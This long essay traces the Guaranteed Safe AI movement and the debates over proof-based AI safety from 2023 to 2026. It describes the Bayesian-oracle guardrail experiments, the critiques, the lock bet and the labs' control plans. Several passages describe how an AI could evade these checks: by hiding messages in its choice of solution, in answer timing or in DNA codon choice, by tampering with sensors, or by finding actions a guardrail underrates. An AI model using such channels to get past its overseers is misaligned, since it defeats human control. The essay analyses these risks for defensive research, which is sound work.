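The network's largest meeting under its own name was the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, held in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025. The organisers were Miyazono from Atlas, Nora Ammann from ARIA and Ben Goldhaber, by then projects lead at the Future of Life Foundation. The foundation incubates new organisations and is related to but separate from the Future of Life Institute. The Beneficial AI Foundation sponsored the summit, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, provided the venue.

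Seven of the nine speakers had co-written the position paper: Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro, Barrett, Dalrymple and Seshia. The other two were Song and Luke Ong, a computer scientist who works on programming languages and verification. The rest of the programme was group discussions and free time to start collaborations. The organisers wanted to find out what was holding the field back.

Miyazono reported the following month that about 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy had attended. The meeting was for leading researchers and funders, so more people were working on GSAI than attended. The organisers were able to bring together most of the position paper's best-known authors ten months after its publication. Miyazono also reported "a few small wins" and hoped that a large collaboration would follow.

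The organisers hoped to hold a second summit that autumn, but it apparently never took place. The summit's page still describes it only as a possibility. Miyazono's November 2025 list of recent events included FMxAI 2025, a conference on formal methods and AI that Atlas had organised, but no GSAI summit. Of those who answered the conference's feedback survey, 70% said they would come again and highly recommend it to colleagues. A small private meeting on GSAI could have taken place without being reported, but by then Atlas was putting its public effort into a broader subject.

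### Still active in 2026, partly under other names

The newsletter changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* with the November–December 2025 issue, and the old web address now redirects to the new one. Dougherty still liked the position paper but thought GSAI was "very scifi", and saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would otherwise do. Dougherty also objected to the word "guarantee" because it didn't suggest layers of imperfect defence. A year earlier, the newsletter had quoted a forum commenter who liked the word because it was a weaker claim than "proof", since shops also guarantee their goods.

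Dougherty wanted to concentrate on AI security, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A proof that a program never reveals a file, like Tegmark and Omohundro's login example, needs no model of human behaviour. By the January–March 2026 issue, so many people were writing about using AI to produce secure, verified software that Dougherty gave up covering it all. The newsletter would instead follow whether anyone applied these advances to AI security, which Dougherty assumed would not happen by default. Several more issues followed, and in one Dougherty invited readers to start a competing newsletter or even take over this one.

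Atlas also turned to other work, and its updates of November 2025 and February 2026 do not mention GSAI. In the February update, Miyazono described a plan to create organisations that would tackle neglected problems in what he called AI resilience, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the protection of model weights. He was still recruiting staff and raising money for the plan. Atlas continued its technical work through CSLib, a library meant to express all of undergraduate computer science in Lean, which Barrett helped lead. Dougherty liked CSLib but doubted that most real software draws much on what undergraduates learn. An Atlas researcher had also started a project to formalise Amazon's software for arithmetic on very large numbers.

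The seminar and the mailing list kept the GSAI name. Horizon Omega had secured funding for the 2026 seminars. On 2 May, Lummis used the list to announce a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on how to certify properties of large language models, such as whether they write secure code. The event page for the talk, *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, lists 54 people who "went", over twice the live attendance that Lummis had given in the appeal. That figure is close to the average number of registrations in 2024, so it may be a count of registrations.

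In June 2026 the series was taking registrations for another talk, *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon of Enclave Intelligence. Moon proposes to verify the software through which an AI acts, rather than the AI itself. The proof assumes that the AI may request any action of the types the software accepts, so it holds even if the AI is hostile or superintelligent. But it covers only what the software lets through, and someone still has to decide which actions are safe to allow.

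## 2024 to 2026: how strong a guarantee the proponents wanted

The position paper accepted both finished proofs and guarantees that hold only in the limit, so people who wanted very different amounts of certainty could support it. Their differences became clearer when they had to answer critics.

### From proof alone to one layer among several

Omohundro wanted the strongest guarantee. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he repeated the argument from his 2023 paper with Tegmark that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that any defence that works against powerful AI must therefore use proof.

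However, Omohundro wanted certainty about fairly narrow questions. Critics had doubted that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesiser, because nobody can prove which sequences are harmless. He replied that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would still hold if the board listed a dangerous sequence by mistake.

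Ammann and Dalrymple wanted proved bounds, relative to a model that represents its own uncertainty. Ammann said that GSAI does not promise "100% safety". She asked only for a sound overapproximation, not an exact model. She also considered only AI systems that might be able to manipulate people or copy themselves onto other computers, but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics, which no existing model would include.

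In the newsletter, Dougherty valued formal methods as one imperfect layer of defence among several. In the comments on Ammann's post, a GSAI researcher with a similar view argued that proofs about each component and the connections between components would leave errors only where the model or the specification fails to match the world. Another commenter thought of GSAI itself as just one of the layers in AI safety as a whole.

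The choice between these views depends largely on the adversary. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get through all three. But an intelligent attacker will look for an attack that all three miss, and then the miss rates can no longer be multiplied. Omohundro's demand makes most sense against that kind of attacker, and Dougherty's approach against accidents and weaker attackers.

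### Three kinds of guarantee

Ammann distinguished three things that someone might prove:

- **A yes-or-no property:** two subsystems never run at the same time.
- **A bound:** the chance that a component gets hotter than 15°C is at most 1%.
- **Convergence to a bound:** a calculation would arrive at a correct limit on the risk if it ran long enough, and its current answer is 1%.

If a method is only guaranteed to converge, its current answer can be badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 theories about a flood barrier fit the evidence, and 999 of them put the risk of opening it at 0.1%, while one puts it at 40%. A computer checks them in random order and reports the highest risk found so far. When it finishes, it reports 40%, which is a correct upper bound. But after 900 theories, there is a 10% chance that it has not reached the 40% theory, in which case it reports 0.1%. In a realistic problem, nobody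 would know how many theories were left to check.

A method called branch and bound starts with an upper limit of 100% on the risk and lowers it. It divides the theories into groups, proves a limit for each whole group, and subdivides any group whose limit is too high. If it stops early, the reported risk may be too high but never too low. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls such a proof "even better" than his own approach and says that Dalrymple proposes to explore it.

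Bengio's approach uses a neural network to sample plausible theories. Including a wrong theory may make the approach too cautious, while leaving out a correct one may make it confidently wrong about a catastrophe. Sampling more theories from the same network is unlikely to expose the omission. He suggests making the network consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only those that people had missed too. This would help with known dangers, but a highly capable AI might create dangers that nobody has written about.

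### The Bayesian oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems. Their oracle has the three components in the position paper. The world model is a set of theories, each with a probability, and the specification is an event called "harm". Before each action, the verifier calculates an upper bound on the risk and blocks the action if that bound is too high.

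They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but some members are much less credible than others. The oracle measures credibility by the posterior, the probability of a theory τ after seeing the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

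The first factor on the right is the prior, the theory's probability before any data. The second is how probable the theory made the data. Here is an invented example with three theories about one action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The products add up to 0.77%, which is the ordinary average risk. The paper's first bound is instead the risk predicted by the theory with the largest product. That theory is C, so the bound is 50%.

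This bound is valid after enough data if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source and the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable and stays there. The oracle selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Since that theory's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, it must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell whether the bound is valid yet.

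The second bound allows for data that are not independent, since an agent's actions affect what it observes next. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The oracle ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm predicted by any theory it keeps. In the example, setting α to 5% excludes C and gives a bound of 2%, while setting it to 0.5% includes C and gives a bound of 50%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the oracle always keeps the true theory, so the bound is correct from the first observation onwards.

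This bound is proved, but it can require extreme caution. If the true theory's prior is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. Bengio has suggested halving a theory's prior for every bit needed to write it down. A theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would then have a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be around 10⁻³². At least one theory that passes such a low threshold will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

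The bound also requires exact posteriors and reliable information about harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, no data can separate them. If the agent tampers with the sensor, the data will favour the second theory. The oracle could still block the first act of tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm, because the oracle keeps both theories until then.

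Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that may be present or absent, and one of 1,024 possible hidden rules determines which features raise the average payout. The agent prefers levers it expects to pay well, but a payout above a threshold makes the machine explode, so reward conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each.

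When α was close to 0, the second bound blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The theorem guarantees 95% reliability only if α is below about 0.00005 and guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001, so it covers only values at which the bound is cautious. The first bound was also very cautious, and the game violates its assumptions.

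Even a guardrail that used the true rule did badly when it allowed a 10% risk of an explosion per turn, which compounds to a 93% chance over 25 turns. The cautious bounds thus had no clear practical advantage over averaging in a game small enough for a computer to consider every theory. Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including excessive caution and the possibility that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the oracle underestimates.

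### Scientist AI and LawZero

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) made the oracle part of a larger plan for a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One component would generate theories, and another would use them to answer questions. The system could assist scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers design safer superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues again relied on a convergence guarantee, arguing that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported that in June Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit to build the system.

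A predictor might still develop hidden aims during training, for instance by imitating people who have aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is unlikely. They impose two main requirements. First, the training data must separate facts from claims. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a contested claim enters the data only as a record of who made it, and the predictor has to judge whether it is true. Second, training must never reward an answer for its consequences. For example, a system that forecasts bank runs must get no reward if its forecast frightens depositors into causing one.

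A guardrail then withholds any answer that would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system stayed silent. A harmful plan would get through only if the predictor consistently understated the danger across many answers. If a plan needed 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. A shared cause could make many errors far more likely to happen together, but the researchers argue that if the predictor isn't rewarded for the consequences of its answers, training does not directly favor the harmful combination. From assumptions of this kind, they prove that training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor.

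The 2024 theorems bounded the real risk of an action, provided the true theory was on the list. The new theorem instead bounds the chance that training goes wrong, and it measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, the ideal reasoner may miss it, and the theorem will still hold. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that use the predictor. It depends on separating facts from claims, for which the paper gives requirements but no complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee", and says that the paper proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

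*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks elsewhere in the system. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the risks and other controls would supplement that estimate. This resembles Dougherty's picture of overlapping layers.

### Verifying the AI or its outputs

Bengio's 2026 argument is about the AI itself, although it relies on how the AI was trained rather than on inspecting its parameters. Most of the coalition instead aimed to verify what an AI produces. Ammann largely agreed with critics that the parameters of large models are intractable to reason about, and Omohundro thought existing methods for proving properties of small networks were unlikely to be practical for today's language models. Both preferred to have a gatekeeper check the AI's proposals. Dougherty likewise described GSAI as leaning towards verifying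 "artifacts of models", and considered proofs about a network's own accuracy only partly relevant.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis was somewhere in between, because it included training new AI systems to be easy to verify. He dropped that work in November 2025, explaining in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The AI would work in a sealed environment and produce an artifact with a proof, and only the artifact would come out. The artifact might be a program containing some small neural networks, each with one job that people can check.

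Verifying outputs works no matter how opaque the AI is, but an output that meets its specification may also contain something unwanted. If 1,024 designs for a face mask are equally acceptable, an AI can use its choice among them to send a ten-bit message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Dalrymple suggests adding perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design qualifies.

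This should work best for problems with a natural optimum. It is harder for software, because many programs can do the same job, and proving that no shorter program would work is usually much harder than proving that one program works. A commenter on Ammann's post also noted that an AI could leak information through how long it takes to answer, and that the leaked bits add up over many questions.

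### Replacing general-purpose AI or accompanying it

Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work such restrictions would allow. Dalrymple has since guessed that tasks with unique, specifiable answers generate 5 to 12% of GDP, though he didn't explain how he reached the figure. If he is right, restricting superhuman AI to such tasks would rule out most of what it could do.

Omohundro was more optimistic about replacement. He argued that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, so nobody needs AI with goals of its own. Ammann saw GSAI as one part of a portfolio.

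Dalrymple says that from 2022 to 2025 he assumed in all his work that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use his method or an equivalent. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible, mainly because of reports that China is trying to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment. He still believes the containment method could work technically, but thinks it won't be ready in time. He now expects both rogue AI and many well-behaved AI systems, and wants the well-behaved systems to use formal proofs to establish trust in one another and form a defensive coalition.

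He expects well-behaved AI partly because research suggests that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so that training on one kind of good behaviour encourages others. He also relies heavily on his own conversations with successive models, which have persuaded him that they are becoming wiser. He admits that his "non empirical vibes" sway him more than the published evidence, so other people have little reason to share his confidence.

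Ammann, who took over the ARIA programme, made a similar but less sweeping change. She concludes in her revised programme thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity.

Bengio has moved towards building agents. His 2025 proposal presented a non-agentic system as the safer path, although that system could also act as a guardrail for agents. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, he said that the same kind of mathematics could turn the honest predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. The paper his team published that summer doesn't prove this, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics doubt the approach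 would be as technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

Ammann's thesis also leaves open how much her programme depends on alignment. The programme assumes that AI can do much of the modelling and proof work without people having to trust it blindly. But she writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she is unsure whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

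## 2024 to 2025: the dispute over whether the guarantees are possible

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson argued in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody would soon obtain strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop that led to the position paper and declined an offer to co-author it, made a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Both critics value formal verification for software. Nora Ammann answered them around the start of 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Steve Omohundro replied at length in online comments.

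### Proofs are about a model

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

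Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but answered that a sound overapproximation doesn't have to be exact. Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which rarely fail because engineers have reliable design rules. An AI could submit a bridge design with a Lean proof that the design follows every rule.

Another commenter objected that these rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule but still fails, and the proof of compliance would be valid. Omohundro accepted that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said this was why engineers needed better formal models. That is a good reason to want such models, but not evidence that anyone can build them.

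Dickson also thought advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann called this a false choice between certainty and guesswork, since a proved bound lies between them. When a commenter made the same point to Dickson, he answered that only a guarantee very close to 100% would be worth having against the worst threats, and that even a 50% guarantee would need a model almost as detailed. He is right that the guarantee must be very close to 100% when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. But a useful bound doesn't always need a detailed model. In the earlier example of two emergency valves, service records alone gave a limit of 0.4%.

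Hatfield-Dodds has a more basic objection: a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time studying the threats directly. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can avoid being vacuous, meaning so loose that they rule out nothing. He added that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. But monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

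The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a useful test of the broader complaint. Researchers verified part of its behaviour in 2015, so a proof about moving aircraft can be informative. However, the proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. Nobody has produced anything comparable for a capable AI in an open environment. Ammann notes that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that GSAI's assumptions are at least explicit.

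Ammann thinks much depends on whether AI can help people write better models. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with modelling in time. He argued that human-level AI would only add more experts to fields where experts had already spent millions of hours. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling too. As evidence of progress, she cited a rise in success rates from 26% to 63% in a year on a standard set of formal mathematics problems. But those problems test the ability to find proofs, where Dickson already expected AI to help.

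### Measuring the starting conditions

A model also needs data on the initial state of the world. Dickson used the human brain to show how hard such data could be to collect. A multi-year project at Google had mapped about a millionth of one brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replied that complete data are essential only for exact predictions. A bound needs much less, as one of Omohundro's examples shows. Suppose a weight of mass m moves on a spring of stiffness k without friction, where x is its distance from the resting point and v is its speed. Its energy stays constant:

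E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a 1-kilogram weight that starts within 10 centimetres of the resting point, moving no faster than 1 metre per second, has at most 1 joule of energy. It will therefore always stay within about 14 centimetres of the resting point, and engineers don't need to know exactly where it started to be sure of this.

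In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow rapidly. If an error of 1 millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, and a bound that allows for it soon includes almost every possible outcome. One commenter doubted that anyone would find a simplification like the spring's for a brain or a large neural network. Omohundro replied that people could still constrain what such a system does, even if they couldn't predict it in detail.

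Ammann's reply refutes the general claim that guarantees need complete measurements. It doesn't show that guarantees are possible for chaotic systems, which she says are a poor fit for GSAI, or for individual people, whose choices the law of large numbers can't average out.

### Manipulation and other things that resist specification

Dickson asked how anyone could prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when it appears out of context, and a harmless answer may end up in a political speech. The proof would have to model the minds of the people the output reaches, and the developer would not know who those people are.

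A commenter who favours proof-carrying code explained that the difficulty also arises in software. It is realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but far harder to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The second proof would have to cover every way other systems could break.

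Another commenter, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, raised a related doubt in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro. Cryptographers have studied security proofs for decades, yet some proofs still turn out to be wrong or to use a faulty definition of "secure". Safety for an advanced AI seems harder to define, and there may be much less time to correct mistakes.

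Ammann would specify which states are acceptable in a particular setting, rather than define safety in general, and use AI to look for surprising consequences of each draft specification. She excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for this. But she also wants to use GSAI to contain systems that could exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation.

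Someone else reconstructed an answer from her post. If a person can safely receive fewer than N bits of information from a hostile AI, and each use conveys at most one bit, then it is safe to keep the number of uses below N. This avoids defining manipulation, but nobody knows a safe value for N. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as a 125-character text message.

The proposal might work for an AI that answers a few formal questions, but Dickson's objection remains unanswered for an AI that people talk to freely, as most users do.

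### Weights are too large to reason about

Hatfield-Dodds said that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact makes verification easier, but he argued that it also makes the conclusions irrelevant.

One reason for the difficulty is that errors accumulate in interval arithmetic, a simple method of calculating bounds. Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The method calculates the lower bound as the smallest first term minus the largest second term, 0 − 1, and the upper bound as the largest first term minus the smallest second term, 1 − 0. This gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0, because the method doesn't account for both terms being the same number.

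Splitting the range into ten pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But if a function has 100 inputs, splitting each into ten creates 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A commenter expected simple interval bounds to be too wide to be informative for a model as large as the biggest Llama 3. Better methods track how quantities are related.

Little disagreement remains on this point, because Ammann and Omohundro also consider proofs about large models' weights impractical. They would instead have a gatekeeper check what the models produce, so the objection does not apply to GSAI's main design. It still applies if the specification relies on a large network to recognise something, such as a person.

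### Brief guarantees and hidden content

Dickson expected any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann answered with the black-box simplex design, but that works only where a later command can still restore safety. Nobody can take back a strand of DNA once it has left the laboratory, so the check before its release has to cover all the consequences, however long they take to appear.

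Other critics worried that an AI could hide something harmful in an output that passed every check. Ammann's answer was the proof of uniqueness described in the previous section. If that proof is too difficult, she would limit how much information the choice of solution can carry.

A gene could carry information beyond the protein it encodes. On average, each amino acid has about three possible three-letter DNA "words", so there are roughly 3¹⁰⁰ ways to write the gene for a protein of 100 amino acids. The choice among them could convey about 158 bits. Requiring one fixed word for each amino acid would remove that choice.

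Ammann's reply therefore addresses messages hidden in the choice of solution, but not harm that the specification omits. If the specification doesn't rule out toxicity and the only protein that satisfies it is toxic, the proof of uniqueness will confirm the toxic design.

### A tool becomes an agent with one added loop

Some proponents hoped to avoid dangerous agents by building AI tools that only answer questions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that this arrangement would not last, because a user could turn such a tool into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and runs the commands.

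Omohundro replied that his work was about preventing exactly this. The resulting agent is still under control, within the limits of the specification, as long as the gatekeeper stays between the AI and the robot, but the gatekeeper does nothing if the user can connect the two directly.

The reply depends on who controls the equipment. Omohundro noted that control would be easier if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. But he thought recent results suggested that even models small enough for a phone might cause harm. If so, the checks have to be in the robots, laboratories and other infrastructure, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies wherever those checks are missing.

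### The DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesisers make strands of DNA to order, and the same machine could supply a hospital or someone trying to build a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The critics thought the two aimed to prove that every sequence is harmless. Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never meant this, and their wording supports him. But the position paper referred to bounding the risk of "harmful applications" of a sequence, so the critics had some grounds for their interpretation.

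Three different properties came up in the dispute:

| Property | What someone would have to prove | What it would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is harmless | It causes no harm in any human body, however people use it | Nothing that counts as harm to humans |
| The virus cannot enter human cells | None of its proteins can interact with a protein on a human cell to cause entry | Other kinds of harm, such as toxins or crop diseases |
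| The sequence is on an approved list | The machine makes nothing else, even if someone tampers with it | Mistakes in the list, and machines without the check |

Proving that the sequence is harmless would require knowing what every protein and RNA molecule made from it does in the body. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that scientists can't identify about 40% of human RNA, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dickson added that the same sequence might cause harm as part of a virus or after somebody inserted it into a human cell with gene-editing tools.

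He also described a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if they were equally simple and never interacted.

Ammann replied that nobody needs to simulate a whole body to show that a virus can't infect it. Scientists could model a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius for each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether that pair could let the virus in. If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 30,000 pairs to check.

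This greatly simplifies the problem, but each check still needs a sound bound on how two complicated molecules behave, and proteins might also act in groups of three or more. The test would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann wanted to combine the test with stocks of antibodies and widespread monitoring, and acknowledged that the whole scheme was too hard for current technology.

Omohundro's list of approved sequences avoids the need for proofs about biology. The biosafety board would digitally sign each sequence on the list, and the machine would check the signature before making anything. The proof would cover the software that checks signatures and the electronics that control the chemistry. Sensors would erase the machine's secret keys if anyone opened it. Engineers already know how to verify software of this kind, though tamper detection is less certain.

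Dickson also pointed out that, even with this modest version, a buyer can't easily check that the machine matches the one described in the proof and has no altered circuits or hidden backdoors. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help if the manufacturer was honest. The board must also account for the possibility that someone could join approved fragments into something dangerous.

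The approved list is the most practical of the three, and Hatfield-Dodds's argument about biology doesn't refute it. But a new sequence isn't on the list, so the board has to judge it with the same incomplete knowledge of biology that makes a proof impossible. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to write a specification for a laboratory that would prevent unsafe outcomes without also blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt, but the list leaves people to decide what to block.

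### Closed domains and general AI

In his comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also accused GSAI's advocates of changing the subject. He wrote that they talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. He acknowledged that different people often make the two claims.

The published proposals partly support him. Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that their approach would soon be feasible and was the only guaranteed path to controlled general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues opened by stressing the danger from highly autonomous and general systems, though they also mentioned safety-critical uses. But the position paper's working examples are mostly things like drones, robots and simple programs.

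The same tension appeared when Omohundro discussed social institutions. His examples included proving that a voting system or prediction market followed its rules. A commenter, who had thought he was proposing protection against superhuman AI, found this more feasible but no longer saw how it could replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest projects were only a first stage, and that more ambitious ones would need a secure foundation of hardware and software.

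Ammann connects the two claims more explicitly. The AI inside the secure container could be general and dangerous even though each verified result released from it was narrow, and the same process could produce many such results. Safer infrastructure would also give a rogue AI, or a person misusing AI, fewer ways to cause damage.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, at least for Ammann's version of the argument, but it also makes the benefits more conditional. Verified software for a water company protects the water company, but it controls a general AI only if the developer keeps that AI in the container and doesn't also sell it as a chatbot. Hatfield-Dodds thought better software security was worth having but "not really an AI safety agenda". Others replied that it could stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model. Security can support AI safety in this way, though preventing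 theft doesn't make a model safe for its owner to use.

Hatfield-Dodds also called GSAI "vaporware", a term for products that are announced but never delivered. Another commenter thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had barely begun. Both agreed that no convincing demonstration existed yet.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, *Provably Safe AI*, listed projects that could test the approach. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. He would risk up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one.

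Omohundro declined, saying that he didn't bet and had claimed only that such projects should happen. Another of the position paper's authors, apparently Goldhaber, accepted. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, the two sides agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design with a proof that nobody can mechanically pick it, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
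- If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were produced, each side gives half its stake to charity.

The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. The team that runs the LessWrong forum would settle disputes. Even so, a commenter asked whether "picking" would include using a device nobody had thought of. Another replied that defining the word properly was much of the challenge, which is another instance of the specification problem.

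A lock is a favourable case for GSAI because it has a few rigid parts and involves no human psychology. A verified lock that survived expert attack would be good evidence that proofs can describe a simple physical object accurately enough to resist an adversary, but much weaker evidence about an AI acting among people. If Hatfield-Dodds won because nobody tried, that would also be weak evidence about what is possible, although it would support his complaint about the lack of demonstrations.

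The proponent later put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. At the maximum odds, $1,000 against $10,000, his bet breaks even at about a 9% chance of winning. As of July 2026, the discussion showed no settlement, and apparently no one had answered Hatfield-Dodds's question about the exact stake. The deadline for producing the lock is 31 December 2026.

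## 2023 to 2026: why most laboratories and alignment groups stayed out

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, worked at Anthropic. None of the position paper's seventeen authors listed Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. These three companies led frontier AI development, and their published safety plans gave almost no role to guarantees based on world models. The larger alignment nonprofits also worked mostly on other things.

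### What the companies did instead

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Only two fell under "safety by design", a category that covers GSAI as well as the theory of agents and attempts to copy the human brain in software.

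The count leaves out unpublished work and ends less than three months after the position paper appeared, so it shows what the companies were doing before the coalition had made its case rather than how they responded to it. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI, which is AI that may be trying to cause harm. By April 2025 this kind of control was one of the two lines of defence in Google DeepMind's safety plan, so a low count in 2024 didn't mean a subject would stay neglected.

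That plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. People may be unable to judge a very capable model's work, so two copies of the model might help a human judge by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. The second line of defence is for the case where this training has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They restrict its access and use a monitor that takes little compute to check everything it does and pass suspicious cases to a more capable monitor.

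Neither line of defence relies on proofs about a world model. However, Shah and colleagues call formal methods a research bet worth making over a longer period when they discuss the plan's limitations.

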